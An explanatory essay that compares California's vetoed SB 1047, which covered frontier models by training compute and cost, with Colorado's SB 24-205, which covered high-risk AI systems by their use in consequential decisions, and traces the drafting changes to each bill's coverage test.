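# Regulating frontier models or consequential decisions: California's SB 1047 and Colorado's SB 24-205

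## Two state bills and two ideas of what to regulate

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205) are artificial intelligence (AI) bills that state legislatures passed in 2024. SB 1047 dealt with companies that train very large AI models and was meant to prevent disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model had helped someone make. SB 24-205 dealt with companies that build or use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a similar good, and was meant to prevent unlawful discrimination. The bills therefore had very different coverage tests, which are the rules that determine which models, systems or people a law applies to.

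Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, partly because he thought it ignored where and how people deploy AI. The law firm Pillsbury, writing about SB 1047, described the underlying dispute as whether AI laws should regulate models and their developers or regulate applications and uses.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

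A model is a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer adjusts these numbers by working through data until the network gives useful outputs. A system is a product or process built around one or more models. Suppose an AI lab trains a language model that can handle text on almost any subject, and a software vendor uses it to build a tenant-screening system. The vendor adds instructions for reading rental applications and a display that shows a score for every applicant. A landlord subscribes and turns away applicants with low scores. The same model may also be used in a homework helper and an airline's customer-service line.

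In laws of this kind, the developer is whoever makes or substantially modifies the model or system, and the deployer is whoever uses the system on other people, as the landlord does. The two bills define developers differently. SB 1047 covered only those who train the very largest models or retrain them on a very large scale, so only the lab could qualify. It put no duties on deployers such as the landlord. Colorado's definition covered anyone doing business in the state who develops or substantially modifies an AI system, which plainly includes the vendor.

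Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of machines that can do 10^20 operations a second would have to run flat out for a million seconds, between eleven and twelve days, to get there. (Documents on the subject often use the abbreviation FLOP, for floating-point operations.)

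Legislators were interested in training compute because it roughly indicates what a model can do. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, explained in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the bill's hearing on 2 April 2024, that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, though performance on any single task is harder to predict. Developers also have to plan and pay for compute in advance, so the figure is available before anyone can test the finished model. The analysis called the most capable models of the day "frontier models" and gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples.

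### Rules on models and rules on uses

Model-based regulation attaches duties to an AI model because of its properties, such as its training compute. Use-based regulation attaches duties to what people use an AI system for, whichever model it runs on. Road law has both kinds of rules. A truck above a certain weight has to meet special safety standards whatever it carries, while a driver needs a taxi licence to carry paying passengers, whether in a small car or a van.

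In the tenant-screening case, a model-based rule would apply to the lab as soon as its training run was large enough, even if no landlord ever subscribed. It would never apply to the vendor or the landlord. A use-based rule would apply to both of them, even if the vendor replaced the language model with a simple statistical formula that a laptop could fit in a few minutes. It would not apply to the lab unless the lab had itself built a product for deciding about tenants.

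The rules also apply at different times. A lab can comply with a model-based rule before anyone has thought of most of the model's uses. That timing is an advantage for preventing a rare catastrophe but a drawback for regulating how a particular landlord treats applicants.

### The two bills

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024. Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel sponsored it in the House. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official record of the bill, the Senate passed it on 3 May by 23 votes to 11 and the House on 8 May by 41 to 22. The Senate accepted the House's changes the same day, the last of the session, and Polis signed the bill on 17 May.

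Colorado's law required developers and deployers of what it called high-risk systems to use reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. Deployers also had to tell people when such a system played a substantial part in an important decision about them, and to offer an appeal if the decision went against them. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

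Few people in Colorado seem to have thought the text was finished. Polis signed it with reservations. The National Law Review's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024) reported that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. The main duties were not due until 1 February 2026, and the legislature had set up a workgroup in a separate bill to keep studying the provisions. TSS Colorado, a news site that covers the state's business policy, reported at the time that business groups mostly asked for amendments or for a task force instead of immediate legislation. It also quoted Alejandra Beatty, a local labour leader, who thought the bill too weak because it let companies audit themselves.

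SB 1047 took longer than Colorado's bill. Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024, the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed it on 28 August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice formally sponsored the bill, which California allows outside groups to do. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association whose regional director also urged Colorado's legislators to consider a task force.

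Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer of a covered model had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and test it before release. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in certain kinds of damage, or comparably grave harm. On its blog Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington expected that SB 1047, if Newsom signed it, would join Colorado's law as a de facto national standard while Congress did not act.

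Neither bill's duties ever took effect. Colorado repealed and replaced SB 24-205 on 14 May 2026, before its duties began to apply, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. California enacted a different law for frontier developers, SB 53, in 2025.

### The federal threshold behind SB 1047

The figure of 10^26 operations in Wiener's bill came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the most powerful general-purpose models they were training or planned to train (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe how they protected the training process, who held the weights, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

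The Secretary was to decide which models this should apply to. Until then, the order set provisional thresholds of 10^26 operations for any model and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. It also required reporting for large computing clusters, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis stated that SB 1047 used the order's threshold. The bill's definition of a computing cluster also repeats the order's figures for capacity and networking speed. But SB 1047 omitted the order's lower threshold for biological models, although it named biological weapons among the harms it covered. It also attached much heavier consequences to the 10^26 threshold, even though the federal government had adopted that figure as a stopgap. The order required companies that crossed it to send the government information,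 while SB 1047 imposed duties of care and a possible ban on release.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and confirmed this in a letter to Congress that opens the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its threshold would have lost its federal counterpart within four months. The federal government returned to the idea in a milder form in 2026, when Executive Order 14409 created a category of "covered frontier models" with voluntary oversight and no licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

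### Connecticut's bill and the European model behind SB 24-205

The nearest precedent for Colorado's bill was Connecticut's SB 2, which failed. In 2023 a bipartisan group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states began meeting to learn about AI and coordinate their bills. State Senator James Maroney of Connecticut led the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, ran its meetings. Maroney and Rodriguez then worked on their drafts together. Maroney filed SB 2 in February 2024, and Rodriguez's April bill largely tracked the version of SB 2 current at the time, according to Byte Back (2024), a law blog that followed both. Unlike that version, Colorado's bill let the attorney general write detailed rules. TSS Colorado found that when Maroney amended SB 2, Rodriguez usually amended his own bill too.

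SB 2 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. The bill went beyond Colorado's by prohibiting deceptive AI media in elections and the spreading of synthetic intimate images (Connecticut General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). The Connecticut Senate passed it on 24 April, but it died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, worried that it might stifle innovation and leave Connecticut an outlier among the states. Colorado had meant to act together with another state, but went ahead alone. Connecticut enacted an AI law on 29 May 2026, two weeks after Colorado had replaced the law modelled on SB 2.

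The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, was part of the background to both state bills. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024), likened SB 24-205 to the EU Act because both take a risk-based approach, putting the heaviest duties on the uses of AI that could do people the most harm. The bill's drafting is better evidence of a link than this loose resemblance, which a sceptic could expect from any sensible regulator. SB 24-205 as Rodriguez introduced it, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), exempted four sorts of system from the high-risk category: those intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human had already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions,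 or prepare an assessment. Article 6 of the EU Act has the same four exemptions in nearly the same words.

Colorado did not copy the whole European coverage test, however. TechNet's Ruthie Barko pointed out that the two laws defined high-risk AI differently. The EU Act relies mainly on a list of specified uses, while Colorado's law classed a system as high-risk if it had a substantial part in an important decision about a person.

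### A law with both kinds of rule

A legislature can regulate both models and uses, as the EU Act does, even though each of the two state bills focuses on one.

One part of the Act applies to general-purpose models. Every provider (roughly, the EU's word for a developer) of such a model has documentation duties, with some relief for open-source releases. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must then assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, unless it can show that the model does not present them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called this threshold comparable to California's, but it is ten times lower. Wiener put the largest models of 2024 at about 10^25 operations, so the European threshold was about level with the largest existing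 models, while California's was above all of them.

The Act's other layer is its list of high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Both layers can apply to the same product. If a bank assesses borrowers with a system built on a very large language model, the lab that trained the model has duties under the compute presumption, and the system's provider and the bank have duties because credit assessment is on the list.

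Colorado nearly had two layers as well. Rodriguez's original text also put duties on developers of general-purpose models, which it defined by their generality, with no compute threshold. Developers would have had to keep a copyright policy, summarise their training content, and explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies wanting to build it into their own systems. The EU Act has very similar duties. Rodriguez dropped this part during the session after industry representatives complained of overregulation, which left the purely use-based law that Polis signed.

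In Europe the two layers now run on separate timetables. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

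## How SB 1047 chose which models to cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text of SB 1047, the final wording that both houses passed and sent to the governor. Whether the bill covers a model depends on how much compute went into the model and what that compute cost, regardless of the model's purpose.

A newly trained model became a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. If a company fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, it became the developer of a new covered model.

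The bill let the developer estimate the cost of training, provided the estimate was reasonable. The developer had to price the compute at the average market rate for cloud computing (chips rented in someone else's data centre) at the start of training, so a later fall in prices made no difference. A lab that owned its chips had to use the same rates as a lab that rented them. Salaries and the cost of data did not count.

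The definition was not limited to chatbots or other general-purpose models, so a weather model would have qualified if anyone had trained one that large. Developers had to be "persons", which included individuals, companies and any other nongovernmental organisation, so the bill apparently did not cover government laboratories.

California's Government Operations Agency was to reset both compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It had to consider how much compute had gone into models reasonably likely to cause critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the new figures. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would remain in force. The agency could not change the dollar figures. These would rise with inflation from 2026, and only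 the Legislature could otherwise change them.

The law firm Orrick (2024) warned businesses in July that the annual updates might widen the bill's reach, but the $100 million floor left little room for that.

### What falling prices did to the threshold

Suppose a lab plans to train a language model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. About two are needed to run the token through the network and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

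6 × 10^12 parameters × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

Training a model that just passes the compute threshold takes slightly more than 10^26 operations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would keep 25,000 chips running continuously for nearly four months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the compute costs about $139 million. At $1.40, it costs about $97 million.

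Training the planned model takes slightly more than 10^26 operations, which costs about $142 million if chips are $2 an hour and just over $99 million if they are $1.40. If the price falls from $2 to $1.40 before training starts, the lab can train the same model and have no obligations under the bill. Faster chips at the same hourly price would have the same effect.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute that $100 million buys | Compute needed to pass both thresholds |
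|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | 2.88 × 10^26 |

With these chips, the two thresholds meet at $1.44 an hour. Above that price the compute threshold determines which models are covered, and below it the dollar threshold does. At $2 an hour, the agency could have covered a few more models by lowering the compute threshold to 7.2 × 10^25, but the $100 million floor would have kept out anything smaller. Below $1.44, lowering the compute threshold would have had no effect, though the agency could still have raised it far enough to exempt some models.

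In its June 2024 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the Legislature might have to change the cost threshold itself if training a model with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the $100 million cost condition had in effect eliminated the 10^26 threshold. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. On the lower estimate, a model just over the compute threshold already cost too little to be covered in 2024. Mowshowitz also pointed out that models below the cost limit would become more capable each year, because $100 million would buy more compute and training methods would improve. Even so, he expected the practical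 damage to be small, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. That seems right for the leading labs. The cost condition mattered more for a company some way behind them, which could eventually have built a model as capable as an earlier covered one without the bill applying to it.

### Copies and fine-tuned versions

Hardly anyone who adapts a large model uses 3 × 10^25 operations to do so. The bill had a second category for smaller changes, the "covered model derivative". It included exact copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies modified in some way other than fine-tuning, for example by giving them access to tools. It also included copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million.

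Creating a derivative did not make anyone a developer. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Suppose a lab published the weights of a covered model and a start-up spent $12 million fine-tuning them. With the chips and the $2 price from the example above, that pays for about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, well short of the 3 × 10^25 threshold. The start-up would have had no duties, while the lab would have had to anticipate such changes when it tested the model and designed its safeguards.

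The Assembly committee doubted that a lab could do this. The original developer was responsible for a model's safety until someone else had added 3 × 10^25 operations of compute, nearly a third of the 10^26 that made it a covered model. But fine-tuning can change a model with far less. The committee compared the amount of data used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to change a model's behaviour. A leaked estimate, which the committee treated as roughly right but not entirely reliable, put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee took to be about 200,000 tokens. On these figures, GPT-4's training data was about 65 million times the amount needed for fine-tuning to start changing a model's behaviour.

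By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model on 200,000 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^18 operations. That is 50 minutes of one chip's time, which costs less than two dollars, although a model of that size would have to be spread over many chips. The threshold for a new covered model was 25 million times as many operations.

These figures do not prove that anyone could make a safe model dangerous for two dollars. A change in behaviour might be a change of tone or a willingness to answer questions the developer had trained the model to refuse. Teaching a model dangerous skills it lacks could take much more data. The committee did not claim to know how much fine-tuning would make a safe model unsafe. It expected evidence on this to build up, so it gave regulators the power to change the thresholds from 2027.

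The Legislature limited that solution in August by adding the $10 million floor. A version that cost $10 million or less to fine-tune could never become a covered model in its own right, however far the agency lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning. At $2 a chip-hour, $10 million pays for 7.2 × 10^24 operations, six million times what the 200,000-token job needs. The floor prevented regulators from giving small firms and hobbyists all the duties of a frontier lab, but it left the original developer as the only party the bill could hold responsible for cheap modifications.

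### Fine-tuning for less than $10 million

The enrolled text left a gap in its treatment of fine-tuned copies. A fine-tuned copy counted as a new covered model or a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less was neither. It also could not count as an otherwise modified copy, because that part of the definition covered only modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". The two-dollar fine-tuning job falls into this gap, along with nearly all the fine-tuning that ordinary businesses do.

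Including the August dollar floor for fine-tuning in the definition of a derivative looks like a drafting mistake. The committee's June text had no such floor, so every fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold was a derivative. In the definition of a covered model, the floor protected small companies from becoming developers, but in the definition of a derivative, it removed the original developer's responsibility for the cheap changes that had worried the committee.

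Most readers at the time seem to have read the bill as if the gap did not exist. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanation of the August text, described a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and added that anyone who fine-tuned with less than $10 million of compute had no obligations. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* likewise treated the original developer as responsible for cheaper fine-tuning. Covington's lawyers, writing on Inside Global Tech, were closer to the literal wording. They wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed more than $10 million of compute, but they also gave 3 × 10^25 operations as the minimum for a derivative, when in the bill it was the maximum.

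A court could have closed the gap in several ways. The bill directed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A company that built a fine-tuned copy into an app had arguably combined it with other software, which would have made the copy a derivative. The original developer also had to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, whatever it cost. If someone caused a disaster with a cheaply fine-tuned copy, the original covered model might still have "materially enabled" the disaster. The mistake would therefore probably have mattered less than it seems, though a developer facing a lawsuit would have had good reason to raise it.

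### Who had to do what, and when

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure that it could be shut down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm, how it would test for them, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's attorney general, who could ask to see the original.

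The shutdown duty covered only training, models and derivatives under the developer's control. A lab that had released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did not need a way to switch off copies on other people's computers, but it still had to assess the risk of publishing the weights.

More duties applied before a developer released a covered model or put it to most internal uses. The developer had to complete a safety assessment before using the model for anything except training or reasonably evaluating that same model, or complying with the law. For example, a lab that wanted its engineers to write software with a new covered model had to finish the assessment first, even if it never meant to sell the model.

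In the assessment, the developer had to determine whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It then had to take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace harmful actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond the permitted purposes.

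Within 30 days of the first release or use of this kind, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance. Every year the model remained in use, the developer had to send a new statement, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also had to review its protocol and safeguards annually and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill made an exception where these duties strictly conflicted with a federal government contract.

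The bill set separate duties for operators of computing clusters that met the capacity threshold in Biden's order and had internal networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the compute for, and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time the customer used that much compute again. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. By requesting these records, the attorney general could have learned of a large training run even if the developer had not disclosed it.

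One provision extended to models below the thresholds. Developers of covered models, and their contractors and subcontractors, could not stop employees from telling the authorities about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model. The provision did not apply to other companies.

### Critical harms

The duties were all aimed at preventing critical harm, but the danger that a particular model posed had no bearing on whether the model was covered. A developer with a harmless model above the thresholds still had to write the protocol and run the tests. The enrolled text listed four kinds of critical harm:

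- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, where the conduct led to death, great bodily injury or loss of or damage to property and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
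- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The last of these would have left courts some discretion, though "comparable severity" would have excluded most ordinary misuse. A model that helped a landlord discriminate against thousands of applicants, for example, would have been left to other laws.

SB 1047 excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for harm from a recipe that its model repeated from a public library book. The second was harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do harm. The third was harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

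The exclusion for public information replaced a broader one. Earlier versions counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee objected that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee admitted that its own wording also had a weakness, because the information people found online might have come from another advanced model.

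### How the coverage test changed

The version of SB 1047 that Wiener introduced in February 2024, quoted in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, selected models partly by capability. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and models that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well on standard benchmark tests. A model that scored lower on a particular benchmark could still qualify if its general capability was similar.

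The words "in 2024" caused confusion because they could be read as limiting the compute threshold to training done that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that they were left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The bill's 8 April version dropped them from the compute threshold but kept 2024 as the reference year for the performance test. Under that test, a model now qualified if it was trained with enough compute to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

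| Version | Newly trained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 2024 model of that size | A derivative, however much training someone added |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | No longer a derivative above 25 per cent of the original model's compute |
| Committee amendments, June | The same, with a power to change the compute figure from 2027 | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations |
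| Enrolled text, after August amendments | The same | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeded $10 million |

The change on 5 June reversed how the amount of compute needed for coverage would shift over time. Under the April wording, the bill would have covered models trained with less and less compute, because training methods improve and developers need less compute each year to match the performance of a given older model. The June version removed the performance test and added the $100 million condition, so falling compute prices could only raise the amount of compute required. Developers could apply the new test before training with simple arithmetic, without predicting benchmark scores.

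Until June, the bill treated any model fine-tuned from an existing one as a derivative, however much new training went into it, so a lab that published its weights might have had to answer for what was essentially another company's model. Derivatives were also exempt from most of the duties, and the definition included exact copies. The Assembly committee noticed that a developer could train a covered model, copy it to different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy. It closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives. The committee also rewrote the definition of a developer. The old definition excluded "a computing cluster", and the committee wondered whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there.

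The committee's other major change was to abolish the "limited duty exemption", which freed a model from most of the bill's duties. The earliest versions required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The 16 April version made this determination optional and renamed it the limited duty exemption. A developer could claim the exemption if its model would be no more capable than a model that was already exempt, or than a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

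The committee gave two reasons for dropping it. The first was that developers had to judge a model before it existed. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a catch-22 that would stop companies from training frontier models. That was an exaggeration, because a developer that could not claim the exemption in advance could still train the model under the bill's precautions. It could then claim the exemption later if its tests found no hazardous capabilities, as *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains.

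The committee's second reason was that the bill assumed models above a certain amount of compute to be inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This argument is more serious, but it depends on how well compute predicts danger. Mowshowitz thought the exemption had been an excellent way to deal with false positives, since the developer of a model clearly behind the frontier only had to say so. Without the exemption, a company that spent $150 million on a model weaker than several already on the market would have had to write the same kind of protocol and send the attorney general the same annual statements as the lab with the most capable model in the world.

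## How Colorado chose which systems to cover

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as Polis signed it, whether software was covered depended on what a company used it for. The act had no compute or cost threshold and no test of what a system could do. The company had to work out whether the software was an AI system, whether it bore on a consequential decision, and whether it made that decision or was a "substantial factor" in it. If all three were true, the software was a high-risk system unless an exclusion applied.

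### The test in order

The act defined an AI system as any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", such as predictions, recommendations or text. The word "infers" was the main limit on this definition. The definition probably covered a credit-scoring formula that a statistician fitted to past loans, but not a rule that a landlord wrote by hand, such as rejecting anyone who earns less than three times the rent. The act left the boundary between the two vague.

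A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer got any of the following, or on the cost or terms: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A lender that approved everyone but charged some borrowers more was therefore also making consequential decisions. "Consumer" meant any individual resident of Colorado, which excluded a Wyoming resident applying for a job in Denver.

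Few companies let software hire or reject people without human involvement, so the act's reach depended heavily on how it defined "substantial factor". An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This included any content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone used "as a basis" for the decision. An employer could therefore be covered even if a human made the final decision. For example, a recruiter might read résumés with an AI score at the top of each. Even if she could overrule the scores and ended up with the same shortlist she would have drawn up without them, the tool was a substantial factor because the scores could have changed the list.

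A compute threshold would have made little sense in this test, because a formula with a dozen variables can lead a landlord to reject qualified tenants from one part of town as reliably as a frontier model can. The act did vary its duties by size in one place, but it measured size by a company's number of employees.

### The same product in two offices

A system was high-risk if, "when deployed", it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. Lords accordingly wrote in *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a system "becomes" high-risk through deployment. Suppose an architecture firm uses a document assistant to summarise planning rules, while a letting agency uses the same assistant to summarise tenants' references and picks tenants from the summaries. The assistant would be high-risk only at the agency.

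(Read literally, the definition was circular, because the act defined "deploy" as using a high-risk system. A court would presumably have taken "when deployed" to mean "in use".)

The drawback for a vendor is that it has to know how customers use its product to tell whether the law covers it. But a vendor also could not escape the law by selling a hiring tool as a general office assistant. In the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports and other groups listed the broad definition among the things they liked because it made the law harder to evade.

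### Exclusions that did little and exclusions that did more

The act excluded eighteen technologies from the high-risk category, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, firewalls and video games with AI features. An exclusion did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Strictly speaking, the list changed nothing, because only systems that met that same test were high-risk in the first place. It may have reassured businesses, and it might have helped a defendant in a borderline case.

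The exclusion that mattered most to chatbot companies worked the same way. It applied to technology that communicated with consumers in natural language to give information, make referrals or recommendations, and answer questions, provided the technology had an accepted use policy that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. A bank's chatbot that explained types of mortgage would have qualified. If the chatbot also assessed whether a customer could repay, and a loan officer relied on the assessment, the exclusion would no longer have applied, however strict the use policy was.

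Any company that offered consumers an AI system to interact with, such as a chatbot, had to make sure they knew it was AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. This duty applied even to systems outside the high-risk category.

Two further exclusions had no such exception, so they could remove systems that the main test would have covered. One applied to systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task. The other applied to systems intended to detect patterns in past decisions, provided they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Because both exclusions depended on intended purpose, a tool meant only to convert résumés into a common format seems to have fallen outside the law even if it garbled foreign qualifications and people lost interviews as a result.

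The act also deferred to other regulators. It did not apply to systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Insurers that had to follow Colorado's separate insurance rules counted as fully compliant. So did banks and credit unions if their regulators examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict as the act and required regular audits for discrimination. Many insurers and lenders might therefore have had little to do under the act, even though insurance and lending were among the eight areas it covered. A company that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

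### How the test changed in three weeks

Rodriguez's original bill, introduced in the Colorado General Assembly on 10 April 2024, used a different test. It covered systems that someone had "specifically developed and marketed", or substantially modified, to make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them. An employer that asked an ordinary chatbot to rank résumés would probably not have been using a high-risk system, because nobody had developed and marketed the chatbot for hiring.

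Two amendments replaced nearly the whole text of SB 24-205. The Senate Judiciary Committee adopted the first, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), on 24 April. Rodriguez proposed the second, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), on the Senate floor, and it passed on 2 May, according to FastDemocracy.

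| | Introduced, 10 April | Committee, 24 April | Floor, 2 May, and signed act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Developed and marketed, or substantially modified, for consequential decisions | Makes such a decision, or is a substantial factor in it, when deployed | The same |
| Substantial factor | A "key factor" in a human's decision | Assists in the decision and could alter its outcome | The same, but only for AI outputs, and including any output used "as a basis" |
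| Decision areas | Ten, including criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services | Ten, including sentencing and parole, and essential utilities | Eight, without criminal justice or utilities |
| Makers of general-purpose models | Developers, with separate documentation duties | Still developers | Not mentioned |

The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) quoted Rodriguez telling the Senate on 3 May that the bill had started with "a much broader scope of technologies". The bill did narrow its coverage of general-purpose models and its list of decision areas, but its test for a high-risk system became broader. The test no longer depended on the seller's purpose, and an AI output no longer had to be a key factor in the decision.

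The amendments also removed two of the four exclusions that Rodriguez had taken from the EU Act. One exempted systems that perform a preparatory task for an assessment. Under that exclusion, a vendor of résumé-ranking software could have argued that ranking only prepares for the recruiter's own assessment, and the law might not have covered much of the hiring software on the market.

### Why the duties for general-purpose models disappeared

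The original bill would have required developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file from January 2026 and review it at least once a year. The file had to describe the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters, how the developer trained and tested it, and the results of an evaluation. The bill exempted developers that published a model's parameters under a free and open-source licence. A separate part required developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

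Byte Back wrote that the duties on general-purpose models were removed to narrow the bill's focus and to answer concerns from the consultations and the Senate committee hearing. The committee's rewrite still counted makers of general-purpose models as developers, so Rodriguez conceded the point between the hearing and the floor vote eight days later. His speech on 3 May fits Byte Back's account. He told senators that discrimination by high-risk systems was "at the core" of the bill. Duties to summarise training data or respect copyright had little to do with such discrimination.

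*Is this bill worth signing?* (2024) argued that the final bill had lost nearly all of its meaningful transparency protections. That was fair for general-purpose models but too harsh for the bill as a whole, because developers of high-risk systems still had to give their customers a good deal of documentation.

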